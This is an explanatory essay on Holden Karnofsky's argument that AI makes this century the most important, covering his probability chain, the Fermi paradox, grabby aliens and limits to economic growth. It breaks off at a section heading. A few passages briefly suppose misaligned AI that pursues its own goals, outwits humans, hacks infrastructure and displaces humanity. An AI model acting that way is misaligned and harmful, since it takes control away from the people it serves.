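# The argument that AI makes the twenty-first century the most important in history

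## What the argument claims and where it came from

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and later Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes bigger risks with its money. In July 2021 he began a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that AI could make the twenty-first century the most important humanity will ever see. He thinks that if AI systems become able to do the work of scientists and engineers, the world could go through many thousands of years' worth of technological change in a decade or less. What people do around that time could shape a civilization that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years.

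Karnofsky spent the first part of his career on bed nets and deworming pills. In Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the PDF that collects the series, he writes that the "wildness" of such claims was probably the biggest single reason he doubted them for years. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says that Open Philanthropy was already using this hypothesis to direct large amounts of money and talent, but the reasoning for it was in whiteboard conversations and loose Google Docs that skeptics couldn't examine and criticize. The staff therefore wrote long technical reports on the parts of the case that mattered most, and Karnofsky then wrote the series to show ordinary readers how the parts fit together.

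### Transformative AI and PASTA

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future." He compares this change to the Industrial Revolution, the Agricultural Revolution and the emergence of humans. The definition depends on how AI changes the world rather than on a specific set of abilities.

Most of Karnofsky's series deals with one kind of AI that he expects to have such effects. He calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, and defines it as AI that can do essentially all of the human work that goes into speeding up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, and Karnofsky doesn't expect anyone to build it in a single deliberate project. He imagines developers training some AIs to write papers, others to criticize blueprints or judge whether a result is original, and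 others to manage the rest, until together they can do everything in research that used to need a person. He coined the name partly to avoid the debates over "artificial general intelligence," since something narrower would be enough for his argument.

PASTA and transformative AI are easy to confuse. The claim that PASTA would transform the world is an economic one, and it could be wrong. But Karnofsky's forecasts give dates for something "PASTA-like enough to qualify as 'transformative AI,'" so the dates partly depend on that claim.

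In Cold Takes' *What is Economic Growth?*, Karnofsky imagines a farm whose families produce only crops. In this example, GDP is the year's harvest, economic growth is the increase in the harvest from one year to the next, and productivity is the harvest per person. Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to an economy that earlier growth has already enlarged. At 2% a year, output doubles in about 35 years and multiplies about 20 billion times in 1,200 years.

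### The five premises

Set out as steps, the argument runs like this:

1. In the long run, a civilization that began on Earth could spread across the galaxy. Its members might be digital people, meaning conscious persons who exist as software, so that someone could copy them, speed them up or reset them.
2. AI could bring that future close by setting off a productivity explosion. More resources used to mean more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. That loop broke about two centuries ago, when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into more children. PASTA would mend it, because an economy can turn wealth into more AIs.
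3. AI of the right kind will probably arrive this century. Karnofsky puts the chance at about two in three by 2100.
4. What comes out of the transition could last. Whoever or whatever is in charge may be able to fix the values and rulers of the new civilization for billions of years.
5. People alive now can affect how the transition goes.

Karnofsky's own summary, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, also has five points, but he divides the argument differently. He includes permanence in his point about the long-run future, which leaves room for a reply to incredulous readers. He grants that the claims seem too wild to take seriously, but says we live in a wild time and should be ready for anything. He needs this reply to keep readers from dismissing the argument without examining it, though it isn't a step toward the conclusion.

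He also names two weak points in appendices to the series. He says he could have done more to explain how complete the automation of research has to be before growth explodes, and how AI would "lock in" the long-run future. Those are the second and fourth premises, and the argument depends heavily on both.

### Two meanings of "most important"

In the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky distinguishes two claims that the phrase covers.

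The more modest claim is that this is the century in which humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events, either because civilization ends or because it changes so much that such humans become a small minority or vanish. One route is digital people. The first of them could copy themselves and work far faster than ordinary humans could follow, so it would matter a great deal who they were and what virtual conditions they started in. The other route is misaligned AI, which pursues its own objectives that don't fit with human ones. If such systems spread across the galaxy, Karnofsky says, humans could permanently lose the chance to have anything like themselves in charge.

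The century is "most important" in the sense that it offers humans their best opportunity to influence what comes after them. The claim covers only humans, and some past century may have been the most important one for chimpanzees. One objection is that earlier centuries also shaped the future, since without them there would be no AI. Karnofsky answers that the effects of those earlier actions were chaotic and unpredictable compared with the effects of actions close to the transition. He ranks centuries by how well the people in them could deliberately influence the future. The first farmers don't rank highly on that measure, even though farming had large effects.

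The bolder claim is that this century could be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. This would be true if the civilization that emerges locks in its values and populates the galaxy for billions of years, and if enough of that lock-in happens before 2100.

If something like PASTA arrives this century, Karnofsky gives the claim about humanity at least a 50% chance and the claim about the galaxy at least 25%. To get the overall odds one has to multiply by the chance that it arrives. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the post on how much evidence such a forecast needs, sets out the chain:

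| Step | Chance, given the step before | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 2/3 | about 67% |
| Humans soon stop being the main force in world events | at least 50% | about 33% |
| Whatever replaces them can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization for billions of years | at least 50% | about 17% |

In the same post he summarizes the chain as a 15–30% chance that the title is true in one of its two senses. The figure is his own, although he attributes it to an imaginary skeptic and it is sometimes mistaken for a critic's reading of him. A footnote ties it to the last two steps of the chain, whose totals round down to roughly 15% for the galaxy and roughly 30% for humanity. The range therefore covers two claims, not his uncertainty about one. The last step is also slightly easier to satisfy than the bolder claim as he defines it, because it requires only the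 ability to create a lasting civilization, not actually locking one in before 2100.

These odds are high enough that he doesn't have to argue from a tiny chance of enormous stakes. In the interview he says he isn't really sure a 0.1% chance would justify much of what Open Philanthropy does, but he thinks the chance is far higher than that.

Karnofsky's argument depends less on the superlative than the title of his series suggests. He says he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call. He would still think the series "importantly right" if he were right about AI and the radically unfamiliar future but wrong about the label, say because something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now. Showing that some other century is more important would therefore not refute most of what he believes, so the premises are more useful targets for criticism.

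### Which premises can fail on their own

Each probability in the chain is conditional on the one before, so multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent. A lower probability for an early step lowers the result for every later one. Karnofsky says he could be somewhat sympathetic to someone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at only one in three, or as high as 80–90%. If his other odds stay the same, one in three gives about 17% for the claim about humanity and 8% for the claim about the galaxy, while 90% gives about 45% and 22%.

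Whether a galaxy-wide civilization is possible does not depend on when AI arrives. If settling other stars proves infeasible, or nobody ever does it, the claim about the galaxy is false, but the claim about humanity could still be true, since digital people or misaligned AI could displace humans without leaving Earth.

If the right kind of AI takes another 500 years to develop, the rest of the argument could still be right, but it would apply to a later century.

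The productivity explosion is the claim that if PASTA is developed, productivity will suddenly accelerate. Economists can test this claim without predicting when PASTA will arrive. If it is false, the galactic future might still be thousands of years away even if AI does all the world's research by 2060. The argument from misaligned AI partly avoids this problem, because systems that could outwit humans, hack critical infrastructure or build better weapons might not need a booming economy first. Karnofsky supports the explosion with growth theory and the record of past growth. He thinks that if the historical evidence failed, the theoretical case would stand but the overall argument would be somewhat weaker.

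Permanence enters the argument only after the transition. Without it, humans may still lose their place this century, but their successors could keep changing course, and a later century could matter more. This accounts for the difference between 33% and 17% in the table.

The last premise, that people alive now can affect the outcome, depends on all the others and could be false even if they are all true. Everything might be settled this century without anyone being able to influence the result, if nobody can tell which actions help. Karnofsky comes close to granting this. He calls the premise a big "if," says that many possible actions might make matters better or worse, and ends the series with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action. If people cannot steer the outcome, his claim that this is the most important century for humanity would also fail, because he defines it by the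 opportunity to steer.

One well-known objection is that any particular century is very unlikely to be the most important because there are so many of them, and that this should count against the conclusion however plausible the premises seem.

### Where the ideas came from

Karnofsky says almost none of the argument is original to him. He credits years of conversation among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time) and in the overlapping rationalist community. He singles out Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-run future; Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend; and Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky later went to work at Anthropic, according to the notes for the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. He describes the work of Nick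 Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, as very influential in general.

The idea that we live at a uniquely decisive moment is older than the series. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the hinge of history, and that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive period. Karnofsky doesn't list Parfit among his sources, but he does answer a paper whose title borrows the phrase, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*

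Most of the argument's technical support comes from reports by Open Philanthropy's own researchers. Karnofsky calls Ajeya Cotra's report the main factor in his dates. She compared the computation that AI developers will be able to afford with estimates of the computation used by human brains and by evolution as a whole. She adapted her figure for the brain from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, so an error in his estimate would affect her dates and therefore Karnofsky's. Tom Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out explosive growth (world output growing by more than 30% a year) before 2100. David Roodman fitted a model to the long history of growth and got an explosion around the middle of this century, though he warned that the projection should be read only loosely.

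Karnofsky disclosed that he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which produced these reports, and noted that outside experts had reviewed most of the key ones. Still, Open Philanthropy believed the hypothesis and was spending money on it before its staff wrote up the case, so the four authors are not four independent sources. Karnofsky said that no expert consensus supported or contradicted his claims, because in 2021 no field was devoted to studying them.

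## Why Karnofsky says every view of the long-run future is strange

Most people will doubt that this century could determine the fate of the galaxy, and Karnofsky addresses their doubt first in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He imagines a reader who thinks the odds of living at such a time are infinitesimal, and far lower than the odds that Karnofsky has delusions of grandeur. He replies that the alternatives are also very strange, whether the reader thinks humans will settle the galaxy much later or is sure they never will.

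When Karnofsky (2021) posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked what he meant by "wild." He couldn't fully spell it out, but he is suspicious of views that put us in an unusually important position, because wishful thinking or ego could easily produce them. He also distrusts claims that something enormous is happening while hardly anyone remarks on it.

### The timeline and the "conservative" view

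Karnofsky puts the galaxy's history on a timeline, with milestones from the first life to beings that build computers and travel through space. At the end he adds about 1.4 billion years for settling the rest of the galaxy. He gets this figure by dividing the distance to the galaxy's outer edge by the speed of a fast spacecraft that already exists, and he thinks it is probably a massive overestimate. If he is right about AI, people today live at the start of the short period when the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated.

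The timeline has a linear scale. A logarithmic scale often makes a chart like this look less dramatic, but Karnofsky says it wouldn't help here because the milestones in the middle would still crowd together. The least odd-looking chart would measure time by its distance from the year 2100, which would build his conclusion into the axis. He also says he isn't endorsing this future. He finds it hard to say whether filling the galaxy would be good, especially if it kept other life from emerging.

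The "conservative" view accepts that humans or their descendants will eventually build lasting settlements across the galaxy, but denies that AI will get them there this century. Perhaps today's AI has deep limits and getting there takes 500 years. Karnofsky then extends the delay to 100,000 years of stagnation in which civilizations fall and rise again, ten times as long as civilization has existed. Yet this timeline differs from his own by less than one pixel on his chart, since each pixel would cover about 15 million years if the chart were a thousand pixels wide.

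So a person who expects expansion in the year 102,000 still thinks we live in a tiny and extraordinary slice of the galaxy's history. Karnofsky grants that this view is less urgent than his own for people alive now.

### Ways the galaxy could stay empty

The "skeptical" view is that neither humans nor anything descended from them will ever spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky names these routes to it:

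- Space travel, or building mines and solar panels on other planets, is effectively impossible.
- Expansion is possible but never happens, because nobody wants it or because opponents block it.
- Settlers can reach many planets but can't keep a presence there for billions of years.
- Humanity destroys itself first. Karnofsky excludes destruction by misaligned AI, since the AI could spread through the galaxy in our place.
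- Another species fills the galaxy before we do. He replies that none has managed it in 13.77 billion years, and that on his timeline only about 1.5 billion years remain.
- Another species already has, and is hiding. It would then be leaving alone the energy of every star we can see, which it could use for its own ends or for defense.
- Everything we observe is a dream or a simulation.
- Something he hasn't thought of.

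Karnofsky thinks the galaxy will probably never be filled, and gives the routes to that outcome a combined chance of more than 50%. But he says he "would feel very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely, so he disagrees only with people who are nearly certain that the galaxy will never be filled. He doesn't divide that probability among the routes, although the division matters because some of these futures are much stranger than others.

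A commenter who posts as evelynciara picked out the least strange view, which is that a disaster could kill everyone and also wreck the electricity and communications networks that advanced AI depends on. Species go extinct on Earth all the time, and humans would be another. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the part from AI at one in ten. The commenter subtracted the second from the first to get one in fifteen for everything else, or about one such disaster every 1,500 years.

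Karnofsky agreed that early extinction would not be particularly wild, but he would still find it wild to think that extinction is certain or even overwhelmingly likely. This concession means he can no longer defend the word "all" in his title, since early extinction is a possible future and an ordinary one. His remaining objection is to overconfidence in that outcome, so he is now using "wild" to describe a person's certainty rather than the world.

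The commenter's figures also make the "conservative" view harder to defend. If the risk stayed at one in fifteen per century, humanity would have about a 70% chance of lasting 500 years and practically no chance of lasting 100,000. Anyone who expects expansion that late must also expect the risk to fall greatly.

### The Fermi paradox

Karnofsky would find our situation normal if the galaxy were crowded, or if space travel and computers looked forever out of reach. Instead, expansion into space looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. This is close to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where all the aliens were.

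Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that people often confuse two puzzles. The first is that no alien civilization has settled Earth, although even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. The second is that astronomers have found no alien signals. Most people who search for signals aren't puzzled by this, because they have covered so little of the sky. Karnofsky's argument depends on the first puzzle, so the limited searches weaken it less.

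The standard tool for estimating how many civilizations to expect is the Drake equation:

$N = R_* f_p n_e f_l f_i f_c L$

The Drake equation multiplies seven terms to get N, the expected number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. The first three are the number of stars that form each year, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three are the fractions of habitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. The last is the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

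People usually put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use a toy example to show why this goes wrong. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time, because a few low draws can make the whole product tiny. Using only the midpoints ignores that possibility.

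They then did the same with the real equation twice, once drawing each factor at random from the guesses in the published literature and once using their own ranges. The widest of their ranges by far was for the origin of life, where their distribution had a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around a median of one origin per habitable planet. With these ranges the average N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Finally, they adjusted the second estimate for the lack of any sign of aliens, which they modeled in several ways. The table gives the weakest and strongest adjustments.

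| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from the literature, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Adjusted for silence from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Adjusted for no settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The adjustments mostly affect the term that nobody knows much about, the origin of life. They cut its median by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, but at most halve the median lifetime of civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, so the absence of visible alien civilizations is only weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

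Karnofsky relies on this paper for his view that intelligent life is extremely rare. If astronomers found signs of it elsewhere in the galaxy, he would change his overall position considerably, because whatever had stopped that species from expanding would probably stop ours. Sandberg's team says that an empty galaxy should cause little surprise, and Karnofsky can accept this and still find our situation astonishing. The team's calculation explains why we might have no neighbors, but a species in a position to fill the galaxy would still be just as unusual.

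The percentages depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, found that the existence of life on Earth sets only weak limits on how common life is, and that the probability assumed beforehand has the strongest effect on the answer. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work out how observers should reason from their own existence, and conclude that life could be rare even though it began early on Earth.

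Baak and Snoek (2026) challenge this more directly in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*. They reran the 2018 calculation but counted humanity as one observed civilization and excluded values of N so low that even we would be very unlikely to exist. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 26% to 2.4%. Karnofsky's argument is about the galaxy, where the chance fell only from 48% to 32%. Baak and Snoek admit it is still disputed whether our own existence can count as evidence in this way.

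### Grabby aliens

The economist Robin Hanson has a different explanation of the empty sky, in which aliens already hold much of the universe. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that evolution had to get through several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce us. If there are $n$ steps, the chance of finishing them within a time $t$ grows as $t^n$. With six steps, their middle estimate, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most stars will last far longer than the sun, some of them two thousand times longer, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today, which makes our own arrival seem suspiciously early.

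Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance with "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and keep new civilizations like ours from arising there. If such civilizations exist, a civilization like ours has to arise early, before they have taken all the space.

If alien civilizations expand at close to the speed of light, most of those near enough for us to see would already have reached us. They would then occupy Earth, and we wouldn't be here to look. So only observers in places that no such civilization has reached yet see a sky like ours.

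The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, estimated from the timing of events in Earth's history; the birth rate of grabby civilizations, estimated from our own date; and their speed, estimated from the fact that we don't see them. By these estimates, grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

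On this account, we would be one of many species that reach this point, each with somewhere between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies to itself. We would still be the first in our own galaxy, so Karnofsky's picture of the Milky Way would still hold. William Kiely, a forum commenter, suggested a similar selection effect to Karnofsky. Karnofsky replied that it did little to make our position less wild, because he would expect to find himself in a later, more populous civilization, and Kiely agreed.

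The model also implies that you can expect even one other civilization in our galaxy's past only if you think fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations ever become grabby, which would make humans unlikely to become grabby too. Karnofsky thinks expansion is much more likely than that, so by this model he should expect our galaxy to have had no other civilizations.

Two of the assumptions can be questioned. Mills and colleagues think there may be no hard steps. Complex life may have been fairly likely to appear once the environment had changed, for instance once oxygen had built up. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but if they are right, there is less support for both the argument that we are early and the comforting thought that the hardest steps are behind us. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that machine industry might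 spread through space without being conspicuous. The empty sky would then be much weaker evidence that no one is out there.

### From a strange era to this century

If we do live in an extraordinary era of 100,000 years, it contains 1,000 centuries. If nothing sets them apart, each has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one in which expansion gets going. If the era lasts only 500 years, the chance is one in five. Karnofsky treats these as two versions of the same "conservative" view, but they differ by a factor of 200 on the question his series is about. The pixel comparison gives no reason to prefer one date to another when both fall in the same pixel.

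Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on the forum, doubted that the strangeness of every future answered the original suspicion at all. The philosopher William MacAskill had developed that suspicion in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* It is that people reason badly about their place in history, so someone who concludes that they live at its decisive moment has quite possibly made a mistake. Garfinkel couldn't see why it should matter to this argument that space travel starting in 100,000 years would also be strange, since that doesn't make people reason any better.

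Paul Christiano replied that the strangeness of our era affects where a skeptic should look for the mistake. Someone who accepts that the era is special but denies that this century is has to believe that the argument for this century is flawed and that we live at a wildly improbable time anyway. Someone who rejects both claims only has to believe that the argument is flawed. Accepting the claim about this century also requires only somewhat more than accepting the claim about the era. So a skeptic should question whether the era is special, which Christiano thinks means doubting that the stars are real or that humanity could spread to them.

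I think this reply seriously weakens the case for dismissing Karnofsky on the grounds that remarkable things don't happen near one's own lifetime, but "somewhat more" understates a factor of 1,000. Garfinkel gave a 20% chance that the most consequential century falls within the next 10,000 years and, if it does, a one in 100 chance that it is this one. Together these make the chance 0.2%, or one in 500.

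Karnofsky said this reconstruction sounded right to him. He agreed that the "conservative" view is significantly less wild than his own, and that a reasonable person could prefer it for that reason. He asked only that people not demand an inordinate amount of proof before moving from that view to his.

One in 500 is much higher than the chance you'd get by treating this century as one among all those that will ever exist, though that calculation needs a fuller treatment of priors. It is still far below the 15–30% chance Karnofsky gives that this is the most important century. To close the gap, other evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 90 for the lower figure and 210 for the higher. Evidence can be that strong: if a medical test catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 99. But the evidence would have to be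 about this century in particular, such as how the economy is growing or how close AI is to doing research, and a timeline of the galaxy doesn't include any.

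## The claim that today's economic growth cannot last

Karnofsky needs more than a timeline of the galaxy to single out this century within our era, and he starts with the economy. World output has grown by a few percent a year in living memory, so most people expect that to continue. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky compares two charts of the same data. The one that begins in 1950 shows steady growth that looks as if it could continue forever. The one that begins in 5000 BC shows thousands of years of very slow growth and then a nearly vertical climb. He thinks growth can't continue at today's rate for even another 10,000 years.

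### Atoms and energy

Karnofsky assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, a figure he chose because the richest economies grow at roughly that rate. The world as a whole grows faster because poorer countries are catching up, and a faster rate would strengthen his argument. At 2% a year, the economy after 8,200 years would be $1.02^{8200}$, or about $3 \times 10^{70}$, times its present size.

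To count the atoms available, he takes the highest estimate he found for the mass of the Milky Way and assumes it is all hydrogen, the lightest atom. This gives about $5.4 \times 10^{69}$ atoms, probably an overestimate. Nobody could bring in more from outside, because 8,200 years isn't long enough to leave the galaxy even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

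Karnofsky adapted this calculation from the economist Robin Hanson's 2009 blog post *Limits to growth*. Vinding quotes Hanson's original figures in *The future of growth*. Hanson assumed that the economy doubles every 15 years, which over 10,000 years multiplies it by $10^{200}$. At that rate, the economy would grow by a factor of $10^{70}$ in about 3,500 years.

Energy use would reach its limits sooner. If it grows by 2.3% a year, it rises about tenfold every century, and humanity would be using as much energy as the sun puts out within 1,400 years. Using the output of all of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars would take eleven more tenfold increases, or another 1,100 years, which is about 2,500 years from now. Karnofsky takes this calculation from the physicist Tom Murphy and notes that it assumes the average star is about as bright as the sun.

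Murphy also calculates, in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, that if people used all this energy on Earth, the planet's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. The heat would come from using the energy, not from carbon dioxide, so a clean source such as fusion wouldn't help.

### Whether value needs atoms

One objection is that economic growth doesn't require more matter. A better song may use no more matter than a worse one, and people could keep finding ways to improve life with the atoms they have. The economist Bryan Caplan, among others, resisted Hanson's conclusion. In a reply on Econlib (2009), he found it strange that someone who had speculated about uploaded brains and an economy that doubles every few days now sounded so pessimistic.

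In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that growth without more matter is possible in theory, then tries to show how much it would take. He imagines a second of someone's life worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He can't see how a second could be worth more, because the year's output already includes that second along with everything else. A "perfect year" would be made up entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the total would be worth $10^{70} \times (3 \times 10^8)$, or $3 \times 10^{78}$, times today's world economy. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that size in 9,150 years.

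This calculation uses $3 \times 10^8$ seconds in a year, but the correct figure is about $3 \times 10^7$, so the total should be ten times smaller. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 116 years ($\ln 10 / \ln 1.02$) to grow tenfold, so the correction brings the date forward by only about that much, to a little over 9,000 years from now.

By the same arithmetic, growth could not last much longer even if the objection is right. At 2% a year, every tenfold increase in the value that an atom can support allows only another 116 years of growth. If Karnofsky has underestimated that value by a factor of a trillion, growth can go on for about 1,400 more years. Growing at 2% for 100,000 years would multiply the economy by $10^{860}$.

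The calculation assumes that each year the world has 2% more of whatever is valuable about its output. Karnofsky sets aside the possibility that GDP overstates progress and could keep rising without people being much better off. In that case, measured GDP might grow for longer, but that wouldn't show that people can keep getting richer at the present rate.

Murphy gives another reason to doubt that the economy can keep growing without using more energy. If energy use stayed flat while everything else kept growing, energy would become an ever smaller share of spending, until one person could cheaply buy all of it. He thinks this is absurd, because everyone needs energy to eat. Energy's share would instead stop falling at some minimum, perhaps 5%, and the rest of the economy would then have to stop growing too. Efficiency gains could delay this, but Murphy thinks efficiency can only about double,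 which would take about 70 years at the typical improvement of 1% a year.

Murphy's claim that the economy must eventually stop growing if energy use does is more open to dispute than the calculation about boiling water. People already spend a far smaller share of their income on food than their ancestors did, even though they still need it. Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on Murphy's claim, since it allows for enormous improvements in what each atom can provide.

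### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky sees three main possibilities if growth can't continue as it is. The first is stagnation, in which growth slows until the economy stops getting bigger, and politics is mostly about dividing what there is. The second is explosion, in which growth speeds up until it hits the limits. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20. The third is collapse, in which a disaster such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends civilization or sets it back so far that it never again grows as fast as it does today. He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely, because the long-run chart shows growth accelerating.

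Other writers don't always treat collapse as permanent. In *Melancholy Hues*, Naudé (2023) argues that the economy is outgrowing what the planet can sustain and that neither cleaner growth nor deliberately shrinking the economy will prevent this. He expects societies to collapse, but thinks people could limit the harm and that a new kind of economy might follow, as different from ours as ours is from that of hunter-gatherers. Karnofsky's three-way division doesn't quite capture this possibility of a collapse followed by a new period of growth.

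The calculation shows that growth of 2% a year can last at most about 82 more centuries, but a limit that distant may have little bearing on the next 80 years. At that rate, the economy of 2100 would be about five times today's, which is nowhere near any physical limit. Karnofsky concludes from the calculation that ours will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. If growth were equally likely to end in each of the 82 centuries, the chance that it ends in this one would be only about 1.2%. Even if it did, it might fade away gradually, which would hardly make this century the most important in history.

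The argument about atoms counts against the assumption that steady growth is normal and that anyone who predicts something else has to overcome a strong presumption. Growth of a few percent a year is only about two centuries old and has to stop at some point, so its recent steadiness is a weaker guide to the future than it looks. But the argument doesn't show that anything dramatic will happen soon. To say anything about this century, Karnofsky needs the other half of his case, that growth has been speeding up for thousands of years and an explosion would continue the trend.

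### The loop of ideas, output and people

Economists explain this acceleration with a loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, and output feeds more people. Karnofsky expects AI to restart this loop. Ideas have a special role because any number of people can use the same one. A farmer who lends out his plow can't use it himself, but he can teach everyone crop rotation and still rotate his own crops.

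*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates the loop with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose people invest enough over a generation to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, as if there were two copies of the economy, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6 and output to $6 \times 6$, or 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled in each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

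Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into a model of population. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence, until the land is shared among so many that income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore increases the population but not income per person. Together, these assumptions imply that a population twice as large should grow twice as fast.

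The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer explains how the loop itself can cause this change. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so as technological progress accelerates, incomes rise above subsistence, and at high enough incomes birth rates fall. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman.

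After that, extra output mostly made people richer. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the loop and the demographic transition together can explain why world output has accelerated over 10,000 years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years.

### Hyperbolic growth

The mathematics of the loop is short. If $Y$ is the size of the economy and $a$ and $B$ are constants, then

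$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+B}$$

Dividing by $Y$ gives the growth rate, $aY^B$. If $B$ is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $B$ is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and growth is hyperbolic.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Solving the equation shows that $Y^{-B}$ falls in a straight line, and when it reaches zero, $Y$ is infinite. The time this takes is

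$$T = \frac{1}{B \times \text{current growth rate}}$$

With growth of 2% a year and $B = 0.5$, $T$ is $1/(0.5 \times 0.02)$, or 100 years. The first doubling would take 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each later doubling would be shorter by the same ratio, so infinitely many would fit into the 100 years.

The date marks roughly when something the equation leaves out would have to limit growth, since nobody thinks the economy will become infinite.

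In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and, apparently as a joke, announced that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Kremer tested the idea using estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of the period. Each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Kremer also found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and so more people at the start, later had faster technological change and population growth.

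Kremer's simple model has $B = 1$. If you apply his result to the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990, the fitted growth rate is 2.8% and $T$ is about 36 years, which also gives 2026. Kremer did not expect this, because his fuller model includes the demographic transition.

Roodman used the value of world output instead of population, because he thinks output is a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of subsistence income. He also built chance into the equation, so that a shock such as a plague affects everything that follows. Output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one of 20 simulated histories and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others.

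When Roodman's fitted model starts from 2019, economic output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model stops working at some point, not as a forecast, but he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. He reads it as evidence that growth is unstable and could spike or plunge. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

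Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high compared with the simulations. The four figures since 1990 were all unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so it seems to miss something about both the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown.

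The slowdown matters a lot for the date. Roodman's reply to Garfinkel, discussed below, gives his estimate of $B$ as about 0.55. With that value, the formula reaches infinity in 2047 only if the world economy was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had doubled over the previous 19 years, which is 3.7% a year. Using 3.7% moves the date to about 2068, and using the 2% of the richest economies moves it to about 2110. This rough calculation leaves out the randomness in his model, but it suggests that 2047 is much too precise, and probably too early even if history is hyperbolic.

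### How good the ancient figures are

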